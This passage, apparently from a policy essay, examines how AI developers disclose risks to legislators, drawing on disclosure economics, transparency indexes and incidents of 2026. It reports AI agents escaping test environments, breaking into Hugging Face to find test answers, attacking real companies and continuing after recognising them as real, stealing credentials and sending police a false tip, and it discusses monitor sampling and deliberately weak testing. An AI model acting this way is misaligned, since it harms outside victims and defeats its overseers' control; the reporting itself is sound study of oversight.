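A company with no bad results to hide would want to prove it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that a private auditor could not certify that a firm had never looked for a risk, but that the state might find out whether it had, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. This may be slightly easier to audit for AI, because of the computing records that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see.

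Real managers are more forthcoming than these models predict. Smith points to a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that voluntary disclosure models cannot explain how often companies forecast bad news. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out late. Some AI developers publish unfavourable results too. But other research Smith cites describes behaviour much like the companies' replies to Congress. Managers on investor calls sometimes refuse to answer questions that ask for amounts of money, places or times, which the researchers attribute to a wish to protect proprietary information.

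### Claims that nobody can check

The argument so far assumes that the developer can prove its score. But much of what companies tell legislators is less definite, like a statement that a model showed "some improvement on cybersecurity tasks". Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found in 1982 that what an audience can learn from claims nobody can check depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the audience's.

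Suppose a developer wants legislators to believe that its safety score is 10 points higher than it is. If legislators took exact figures at face value, a developer with a score of 50 would claim 60. Legislators would learn to subtract 10, the developer would start claiming 70, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

A vaguer claim can be credible. Suppose developers use only two phrases, "serious concerns" and "no serious concerns". Legislators take the first to mean a score between 0 and 30 and estimate about 15, and they take the second to mean a score between 30 and 100 and estimate about 65. A developer with a score of 30 would like them to believe 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it does not care which phrase it uses. Developers below 30 prefer the first phrase, and those above 30 prefer the second. No developer has a reason to lie, and legislators learn which of two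 broad groups a model belongs to. They cannot learn more, because no system of three or more phrases is stable when the gap between the true score and the one the developer wants them to believe is 10 points. If the gap is 25 points or more, even a two-phrase system is unstable.

A developer that wants the highest estimate it can get, like the 120 in the earlier example, is well past that limit. It will say "no serious concerns" whatever its score, so legislators should ignore the phrase.

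Vague statements would not last long if readers could check them. Grossman's buyer hears "at least six apples" and concludes that there are six, so the seller gains nothing by being vague. But "some improvement" has no agreed lower limit, so nobody can work out the worst result it allows. Grossman gave the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient cannot check because the claim does not specify what "best" means. A company's lawyers have another reason to prefer vague wording, because a rival can test a precise figure and a prosecutor can show that it was false, and neither is easy to do with "some".

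Grossman proposed warranties for claims that are too expensive to check. A seller who knows that a car is reliable loses little by promising to pay for breakdowns, so buyers should distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. An AI developer could likewise promise to pay for any break-in that its model carried out, and would expect to pay little if it believed the model was harmless. But the promise is worth less if the developer cannot pay, and a developer with $500 million in revenue could not cover many attacks that each cost $1 billion. Victims would also have to establish which model had attacked them before they could claim.

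### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

A legislature that cannot rely on voluntary disclosure can order developers to publish whatever they find. A developer can then legally avoid publishing bad results by not running the tests that might produce them.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, concluded that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory, a result they called paradoxical. Suppose everybody knows a developer could easily run a certain test. If disclosure is voluntary, legislators will suspect a silent developer of hiding a terrible result, so it might as well run the test and publish. If the law punishes hiding results, legislators can assume that a silent developer has none, so it can skip the test without arousing suspicion.

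Polinsky and Shavell found the same effect among firms that have to pay for their tests, and the 120 developers show how large it can be. When disclosure is voluntary, a developer that does not test gets an estimate of 33. A developer that tests has a one in three chance of scoring below the threshold, in which case it stays silent and also gets 33, and a two in three chance of publishing a score that averages 67. Its average estimate is therefore about 56, and it should be willing to pay the equivalent of 22 points for the test. When disclosure is compulsory and everyone obeys, a developer that tests gets 50 on average, and so does one that doesn't. It has no reason to pay anything. (Polinsky and Shavell's firms do have some reason left, because they can adjust their prices to what they learn.)

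They find that either reporting duties or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on the numbers. In their model, voluntary disclosure has the advantage that firms test more and so publish more good news, but the bad news stays hidden. That is little help to legislators, who mostly want the bad news. The extra tests would still have some value, because a company that knows about a danger can fix it, an employee can report it, or a subpoena can uncover it.

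Developers have even less reason to test when a bad result has legal consequences. Suppose a law bans any model that scores below 30 and requires developers to report every score. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a developer that tests its model takes a 30% risk of losing it, which it could avoid by not testing. If the company expects the model to earn $2 billion in profit, testing reduces that expected profit by $600 million, not counting the price of the test. If all developers reason this way, none will test, and the ban will not stop any dangerous models.

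Developers also differ in how much they know before they test. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* argues that when owners already know more about an asset than buyers do, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the ideal amount of investigation, and voluntary disclosure can sometimes do better. Engineers who have watched a model solve many hard hacking puzzles may put its chance of failing a safety test at 80%. Their company has more to lose from the test than a company with a mediocre model, so the most dangerous models are the most likely to go untested.

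However, developers have good reasons to test that have nothing to do with reporting duties. A company that sells a coding assistant has to know how well it codes, and the tests that measure this also reveal a good deal about its ability to hack. Tests of whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon have much less commercial use, so a reporting duty would probably discourage them more. Liability is another reason to test. Polinsky and Shavell's analysis implies that if companies had to pay for any harm their models caused, they would want to know the risk whether or not they had to publish it.

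The state laws now in force or about to take effect are also much milder than the imaginary ban. Neither California nor New York forbids the release of a model because of a test score, so a bad result causes a company some embarrassment and perhaps drives away some customers. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a ban, because a finding by an independent verification organisation could lead the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model.

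Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, argued that discouraging some tests does no harm. He found that sellers who can keep quiet test too much, and that requiring them to disclose is desirable. He distinguished information that only tells somebody early what an asset is worth from information that can make it worth more. A test that finds a repairable flaw gives the second kind, and a seller who must disclose still gains from it because buyers pay more for the repaired product. But an AI developer that prevents an attack on a bank does not collect the money the bank saves, so Shavell's conclusion is less reassuring for dangerous capabilities than for ordinary goods.

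Heavier penalties for hiding results do not necessarily lead to more disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* found that higher damages, or a better chance of catching a seller who hides something, can make the seller disclose less often. This can happen when buyers who expect compensation worry less about a seller's silence and pay more for a product the seller hasn't described. AI fines go to the state, so legislators would get no compensation, but they too might worry less about a developer's silence if they assumed that fear of a fine had made developers honest.

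### Deliberately weak tests

A developer that is afraid to skip a test can run a weak one instead. Test results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning how well the testers draw out a model's abilities, so a company can influence a result without falsifying anything.

Suppose the model that took over the replica bank network has a true success rate of 30%. Ten attempts will produce at least one takeover 97% of the time. If the company makes only two attempts, it has a 49% chance of seeing none. If it makes ten attempts with a smaller token budget, and that cuts the success rate to 5%, the chance of seeing none is 60%. In either case, if it saw no takeovers, the company could truthfully report that the model had failed to take over a simulated bank.

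Weak testing is harder for outsiders to spot than a missing test, because it still produces a result. It is also harder to condemn, because budgets are limited and even AISI caps the tokens it allows on its standard hacking tasks. An investigator would have to show that the company chose a small budget to get a good result, but its engineers could say they were saving money.

Companies may prefer uninformative tests even when they have no particular danger to hide. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) studied sellers who do not yet know the quality of what they are selling and can choose their own test. They concluded that pass-or-fail tests were likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard for a pass. A report that a model stayed below its developer's danger threshold is a pass-or-fail result.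 It does not distinguish a model that barely passed from one that could not attempt the attack being tested, and it is even less useful if the developer set the threshold.

### Requiring the test itself

The law can remove the advantage of ignorance by making the test compulsory. If the law bans untested models as well as those that score below 30, a developer has a 70% chance of being able to sell its model if it tests and no chance if it doesn't. The developer whose engineers expect an 80% chance of failure would still take the test, because it couldn't sell the model otherwise. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly regulate how firms look for risks, it should make them disclose what they find.

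They doubt that governments know enough to do this well, and they illustrate the problem with American product safety rules, which require specific tests and leave others to the manufacturer. Bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and they need not test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame of a set intensity and check its fire resistance for 30 minutes, but they need not check for longer or find out whether the smoke is poisonous.

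Compulsory tests also cost money. In *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a staff paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Golding (1982) found that mandatory testing could leave society better or worse off. For frontier models, testing is probably worth the cost, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford to have its model attack a simulated network a hundred times.

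Chemical regulation gives some idea of what happens when companies must report dangers but don't have to test for them. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 made companies report evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but it did not make them test new chemicals before selling them. In 2005 GAO reported an official estimate that only about 15% of companies' notices about new chemicals included any health or safety test data. This shows that a duty to report dangers can coexist for decades with very little testing for them, though it does not prove that the duty discouraged testing, since companies also saved money by not testing. Congress made it easier for regulators to order tests in 2016. The European Union had already gone further. Its "no data, no market" rules, which took effect in 2007, require companies to register most substances, with safety information, before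 selling them in quantity.

Outside testing can also make it harder for a developer to stay silent. *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Mass, 2024) models an audience that can run a limited test of its own and a speaker who decides what to disclose knowing which test the audience has chosen. The most informative test is not the best one for the audience, because the choice of test also affects what the speaker reveals. A committee with technical staff, or a government tester that reported to it, could choose its own tests partly for their effect on what developers disclose.

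Rivals also have a motive to test each other's products. In *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, Plambeck and Taylor (2015) studied firms that look for violations to get a competitor's product off the market, and found that testing by a regulator crowds out this activity. This gives regulators a reason to focus on what rivals cannot reach, which in AI means unreleased models and versions without safeguards.

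Any test that a law describes in detail will also become outdated quickly. If a law had made AISI's expert-level hacking exercises the compulsory test in 2024, it would have cleared every model on the market that year. Within two years, it would have needed harder exercises to tell the strongest models apart.

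## What developers have disclosed and what they have left out

Researchers can measure part of what AI developers disclose by comparing the documents that companies publish. Evidence also comes from the hacking incidents of 2026, because the companies later published dates that show when they first noticed each problem and how long they took to make it public.

### Results with and without safeguards

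In early 2025 Bowen and colleagues checked whether six companies had published safety tests of their models both with and without safeguards. Only OpenAI had clearly done so, for its o1 model.

| Company and model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes, with scores | Yes, with scores |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, but only whether the model crossed a threshold | No |
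| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, without refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen 2 | No | A brief check of refusals |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Even the companies that tested without safeguards described those tests vaguely. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude but did not say how often it still refused. Meta described some hacking tests as "without guardrails", but the model kept refusing requests, which suggests some safeguards were still on.

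Google had published no danger tests of Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards removed, but it let customers train the model further on their own data without restricting what the data contained. Bowen and colleagues argue that this made the safeguards trivial to remove.

These models date from 2024, and practice has improved since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with testing "helpful-only" versions of their models, which have no trained refusals. It found Google DeepMind's model cards (the company's name for system cards) slightly less detailed than the other two companies' system cards.

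### Scores and grades

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they publish about building, testing and distributing their main model. The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

Part of the fall comes from a harder test. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions for 2025 and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. They also collected the information themselves for six companies that did not submit a report, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

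But scores fell by very different amounts among companies that faced the same new questions. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14 and Meta 29, about half its earlier score. Some companies also stopped publishing some facts. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

IBM scored 95, so a commercial company can answer nearly all the questions. However, IBM's models are not among the most capable, and it has fewer dangerous results to report. The five large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If people reliably took a company's silence as a sign that it had something to hide, the better companies would keep publishing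 more to set themselves apart.

The index covers much that has little to do with mass harm, such as how companies pay the people who label their data. The Future of Life Institute's index is closer to legislators' concerns. Its seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. For sharing information, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, and the other five a D or D−. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a safety framework.

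These grades are an advocacy group's judgements, and they depend on what companies choose to reveal. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. By then Claude models had broken into at least one outside company during tests, but Anthropic did not know, so the reviewers could not have considered it when they gave Anthropic the highest grade.

### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but published nothing official about its dangers until 22 days later, when it put out a six-page model card. A fuller card followed on 28 April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking promises it had made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to be open about how it tests its models. Google had described the March release as experimental, and said it was meeting its commitments.

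Like Google, OpenAI and xAI have released models without publishing a system card or model card at launch. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card about six weeks later.

Late cards are the easiest omission for outsiders to catch because the release is public. The parliamentarians needed only the release date and the card's publication date to make their complaint. California's law now requires large developers to publish their reports at release, which should make such delays rarer for the models it covers.

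### OpenAI and Hugging Face

An omission is much harder to notice when the event happened inside a company's own test systems. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, when its AI agents broke out of the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers.

Hugging Face made the break-in public first, on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, that the company did not know which model the agent used, and that it had told law enforcement. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally".

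OpenAI's later technical report, published in late August, gives a less flattering account:

- **Around 26 May:** An OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging notes on an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they should not have.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** Staff found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, the software that supplied code packages to the test environment. They took it offline and fixed some of the flaws, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
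- **8 July:** Agents got back onto the internet.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **19 July:** OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems.
- **20 July:** Investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face and connected the two cases.

The alert that began OpenAI's investigation therefore came six days after the Hugging Face break-in had ended and concerned a different set of attacks. The July sentence about discovering the activity was defensible because OpenAI's staff did find the connection, but most readers would have concluded that OpenAI had caught the break-in itself.

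The first statement also omitted the warnings from May, June and early July. OpenAI first described the May activity at a conference in Las Vegas in August, according to Fortune (2026). The outside investigators OpenAI let in could examine only the period from 26 June, so the public has only OpenAI's account of May. In the technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that some of the warnings "could have triggered an earlier response".

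On 28 July OpenAI added that its agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack. It also corrected its earlier July statement, which had called one of the models "pre-release". The model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted this short update with Hugging Face's long account.

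The technical report that followed was detailed and included findings that embarrassed OpenAI, such as the decision in June to let the test continue. A legislator who waited until the end of August would have learned most of what is now public about the incident, but the July statement did not mention that staff had seen agents get out of their test environment about seven weeks before the break-in.

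### Anthropic's three companies

Anthropic began checking its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. It notified its testing contractor and the victims on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April.

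In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The test environment belonged to the contractor, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected to the internet. Claude then attacked real systems as though they were part of the exercise:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. It eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on.
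- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude stole and used.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the attack.

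The break-ins were hard to find because they were rare, occurring in only six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A company that checks a random 1% of runs has about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of those six, and one that checks 10% has about a 47% chance. Outside auditors who sampled transcripts at the same rates would have the same chances.

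A wider search later turned up a fourth incident, according to SecurityWeek, and Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. By the end of August it attributed them to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: reasoning that explained away evidence that the targets were real, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. A committee that had read only the July post would have a milder explanation than the one the company now gives.

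### A false tip to the police

On 9 October Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

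In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

Anthropic had carried out two reviews in the meantime, one in July of cybersecurity tests and one in August of recent tests of models it had not yet released. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, which may be why neither review caught the tip. A company can honestly report that it has reviewed its records and still leave out whatever the review did not cover.

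| Event | When it happened | When the company noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents pass notes to one another | From 12 May | About 26 May | August, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | July | About two months later | October, from Anthropic |

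### How much credit the companies deserve

Anthropic's July disclosure is the best evidence that developers will volunteer bad news. Anthropic could have fixed the fault quietly, because two of the victims did not know about the attacks and state reporting laws probably did not cover the incidents. Instead, it made the incidents public within a week of finding them and urged other developers to search their own records.

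OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence because the company had good reason to expect to be identified. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server among the traces the attacker left. OpenAI still deserves some credit for announcing its role the day after it made the connection.

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) praises both companies for disclosing the incidents but argues that no independent institution would have discovered them or required anyone to disclose them. The paper uses this argument to support the FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors. The argument is strongest for Anthropic's incidents. The package registry's security systems removed Claude's malicious package but could not trace it to an AI company's test.

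The argument is slightly overstated in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face detected the attack on its own. Outside testers can also reveal incidents that happen in tests they run. On 4 August Britain's AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a hacking test for which AISI had deliberately given it access.

Anthropic was willing to report the April incidents as soon as it found them, but it did not look for them until July. When a developer has announced no incidents, the public cannot tell whether it has ever searched its records.

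Outside investigators may reduce this uncertainty. Anthropic hired METR to investigate its incidents for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic said METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents and employees could share confidential information with METR's staff. These terms are broader than those OpenAI gave its investigators in the summer, and they would allow METR to find incidents that Anthropic had missed.

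### Models that the public cannot use

An internal research prototype did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and another unreleased model was responsible for one of Anthropic's break-ins. Models like these usually have no system card.

In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Employees said the models had been hard to contain or control in tests, and many no longer believed that the strongest could be safely released. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. Employee accounts like these do not give legislators a figure such as the three takeovers in ten attempts, which a committee could compare with the results for a public model.

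The companies publish some information about internal use. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, which was available only to selected customers, Anthropic wrote that its staff used the model heavily for coding and for generating data. OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's index to disclose how its external tests relate to internal use. It reported that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company.

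Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, proposed in April what a fuller account would include. They point out that California's law and the EU's Code of Practice require some reporting on internal use without specifying what information companies should provide. Their proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside a developer, such as AI research or maintaining core systems, even if the public can use it too. It has four parts:

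- **Capabilities:** how the internal model is related to the public ones, how it scores on a few public tests of AI research ability, and whether it is much better in areas such as hacking.
- **Usage:** what work it does, how long it runs without human direction, and what share of the changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews.
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tested if the model can fool the monitors.
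- **Governance:** who can use the model, which uses the company prohibits, and how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour.

Developers would update the test scores after each major change to an internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner. The public would see summaries, while auditors and regulators would see the sensitive details. Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure carries risks. News that a company had shifted most of its computing power to internal research could push rivals to speed up, and a detailed description of safeguards could help attackers, or a model with bad goals, get around them. They think limiting the sensitive details to trusted recipients would address most of these risks.

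Under this proposal, a developer whose internal model had taken over the replica bank network would have to acknowledge a large improvement in hacking ability, but would not necessarily have to disclose the number of takeovers. The proposal's questions cover how a company handles incidents but not how many it has had, so OpenAI could have answered all of them in June without mentioning the message board. Charnock and colleagues note that the strongest models may be close to the maximum score on the public tests they suggest, which would make further improvement hard to detect.

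### What companies disclose readily, late and rarely

Developers readily publish test scores that help sell a model and general descriptions of their safety tests. Leading developers also disclose some of their models' bad tendencies. Anthropic's system cards had already described the two model faults that the company later blamed for the July incidents. A careful reader could have learned that Claude sometimes behaved recklessly, but not that it had acted this way toward a real company.

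Developers tend to disclose incidents late. In the 2026 cases, the companies published quickly once they knew an outside organisation had been harmed, but they took longer to disclose near misses, such as the agents' activity in May.

Wan and colleagues found that companies revealed least about the data and computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and how the models affect the economy. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used. If a model was trained on the answers to a hacking test, a high score overstates its ability.

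Developers also publish little about misuse. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to examine what 13 developers had published about the effects of their models, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). It found that companies report child sexual abuse material but that nobody outside them knows how common most other misuse is. A legislator therefore cannot find out, for example, how often customers ask a model to help attack a bank.

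The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found no human uplift trials for any of the main models they graded. These trials compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help, so their results are closer to what legislators want to know than a model's quiz score. The companies may not have run any for those models, or may have run them without publishing the results.

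The evidence for these judgements has large gaps. The transparency index scored models from 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's evidence predates the summer's incidents. Neither can include tests that a company ran but never mentioned.

For the same reason, the delays in the 2026 incidents are probably shorter than is typical. The table above includes only incidents that a company has found and disclosed, so it omits any that a developer has not yet found or has decided to keep quiet. A similar table made in June 2026 would have omitted Anthropic's break-ins from April.

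## Would better information change what legislatures do?

By the end of August 2026, members of Congress could read OpenAI's own report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By early December, Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Better reports, tests and audits are worthwhile for a legislature only if legislators need the facts and would act on them, and sceptics doubt both.

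### The case for using existing law

On 2 December two House subcommittees discussed the year's break-ins at a hearing, *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (House Oversight Committee, 2026). Representative Eric Burlison said the country already had laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers. He wanted to know "where our existing laws are inadequate before we start writing new ones" (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). He also thought the technology would probably look entirely different by the time a new rule took effect.

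Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said existing laws could work because people set up and supervised the tests behind the summer's incidents. The law can require those people to take reasonable care, he said, and hold them responsible if they don't. The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can already investigate how well AI developers secure their systems.

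Burlison and Chilson were talking about legal powers, but one can infer from their position that a legislature needs to know fairly little about what AI models can do. A duty of reasonable care is worded the same whatever a model can break into. A court or agency finds the facts of each case afterwards and can compel a company to produce them. If a developer's model took over a replica bank network in three of ten attempts and later robbed a real bank, a judge would need to know about the test, but Congress would not. A general duty also stays useful longer than a rule built around a particular hacking exercise, which the next generation of models may complete easily.

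Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give legislators a different reason to look beyond capabilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than the models' abilities will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. One could infer that a legislature worried about banks would learn more from studying banks than from reading system cards. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they want society's resilience to become central to managing the risks. A committee that agreed could fund better defences without knowing which model was strongest.

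That inference has limits. Kapoor and colleagues also want evidence about AI progress, and they are founding a research organisation partly to collect it. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research, as an early warning of AI that improves itself. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The need for organisational change also probably slows defenders more than attackers. A criminal gang can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a bank has to test and approve each repair to its systems.

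### Finding out where existing law fails

The answer to Burlison's question about where the laws are inadequate depends partly on what AI models do. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes people criminally liable only if they intended to access a computer without authorisation. In many of the 2026 cases nobody had asked the AI agent to break the law, as CyberScoop pointed out, so prosecutors might have no one to charge. Johnson (2026) reported in October, in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that existing law might offer no clear-cut way to make the companies face consequences. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested amending the act to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks.

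Legislators could see this gap only because they knew how the break-ins had happened. If OpenAI had disclosed just "a security incident involving an AI system", they might have assumed that an employee had ordered the attack and that the act covered it.

Chilson accepted that a new duty to reduce grave risks might be justified if regulators found that current law "gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harms". Whether current law does so depends on how much harm a model could cause. If a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, its developer is worth $20 billion, and victims can sue successfully, the company faces an expected bill of $10 million a year. That equals the expected harm, so existing law gives the company the right incentive. If the damage would instead be $200 billion, the expected harm is $2 billion a year. But the company can lose only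 what it is worth, so its expected bill is at most $200 million, and it has at most a tenth of the incentive it should have. A legislature that doesn't know how much damage the models on the market could do can't tell whether lawsuits are enough.

Existing law also works only if somebody notices the harm. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into learned of it only from Anthropic, and a victim who doesn't know about an attack can't sue. At the December hearing, Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology urged the government to implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Without it, he said, companies might report incidents only "in some soda straw way". He still had to ask four years after Congress passed the act, which also gives some support to Burlison's point about delay.

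Congress can decide whether existing law is adequate without following every benchmark. Legislators need a rough idea of the worst damage current models could do, whether models do harmful things that nobody asked for, and how often victims find out.

### Do officials act on evidence?

Useful facts make no difference if legislators ignore them. Researchers have run randomised experiments on whether officials respond to evidence, though none of those described here concerned AI.

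*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes an experiment with the veterans' caucus of an unnamed US state legislature, covering 76 legislators and 16 bills affecting veterans. Zelizer randomly chose four of the bills for each legislator, and a caucus staffer explained them in a private meeting, with a short printed summary of the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. The staffer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. All 76 agreed to a meeting, and the staffer briefed 74 in person.

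Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1% of the others. The difference is 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 10), an increase of more than 60%. Zelizer found almost the same effect for bills that reached the floor, which every legislator would have heard of, so the briefings probably did more than draw attention to obscure bills.

One bill contained a serious drafting error, and the briefings were critical of it. Among legislators who had not been briefed, 93% voted for the bill, and support was about 17 points lower among those who had. This is only one bill, which Zelizer picked out afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests that a briefing can reduce support for a bill as well as raise it.

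The briefings mostly affected legislators who already tended to back the sponsor's bills. Cosponsorship rose from 5.1% to 10.7% among those with an average record of backing them, but hardly changed among those who rarely did. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, concluded that better information can polarise a legislature. A briefing on the three bank takeovers might similarly persuade members who already lean towards regulating AI without changing the views of the rest.

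The setting also made it unusually easy for evidence to influence legislators. They were part-time and had few staff, and almost everyone wants to help veterans. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans' groups, so the briefings probably had less competition than usual. Powerful lobbyists did, however, oppose the bill with the drafting error. AI companies, by contrast, spend millions of dollars a year lobbying Congress. Zelizer doubted that a one-page report would change US senators' positions on a subject as prominent as Obamacare.

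Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether research changes what governments do. At a convention in 2016, they invited a random 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, which trials in several countries had shown to increase payment. About 38% of those invited came. Researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and asked whether they sent reminders.

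Among mayors who had not been invited to the session, 32% adopted the policy. Attending raised that figure by about 10 percentage points. Because mayors chose whether to attend, Hjort and colleagues compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, then scaled up the difference to account for invited mayors who stayed away. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. It also implies that an invitation by itself raised adoption by only about 4 points, which is closer to what a legislature could expect from publishing a report that most members never open.

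In a second experiment, 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and many then saw the result of a real study. On average they moved their estimates towards the result, although about a quarter did not change theirs at all. Larger studies influenced them more, but by less than the sample sizes justified. One study had about 11 times as many participants as another, and by Hjort and colleagues' rough calculation it should have had about 11 times the influence relative to the officials' earlier beliefs, but it had only 1.8 times. A committee might likewise treat three successes in ten attempts and 300 in 1,000 as nearly the same evidence, although the second gives a far more precise estimate.

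Mayors can act on new information more easily than legislators can. A mayor convinced that reminder letters work can order them sent, and the letters are cheap and offend few people. A House member convinced that AI needs regulating has one vote in 435 and usually cannot schedule a debate. If briefings raised cosponsorship in the House as much as they did in Zelizer's state, a bill would gain about 23 cosponsors, but it would still need a majority and leaders willing to bring it to the floor.

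### Congress after the summer's disclosures

The events of 2026 are a less controlled test, but they concern AI. Members of Congress learned more about dangerous AI behaviour between July and September than in any earlier period, and Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September.

| Proposal | Furthest stage reported by early December 2026 |
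|---|---|
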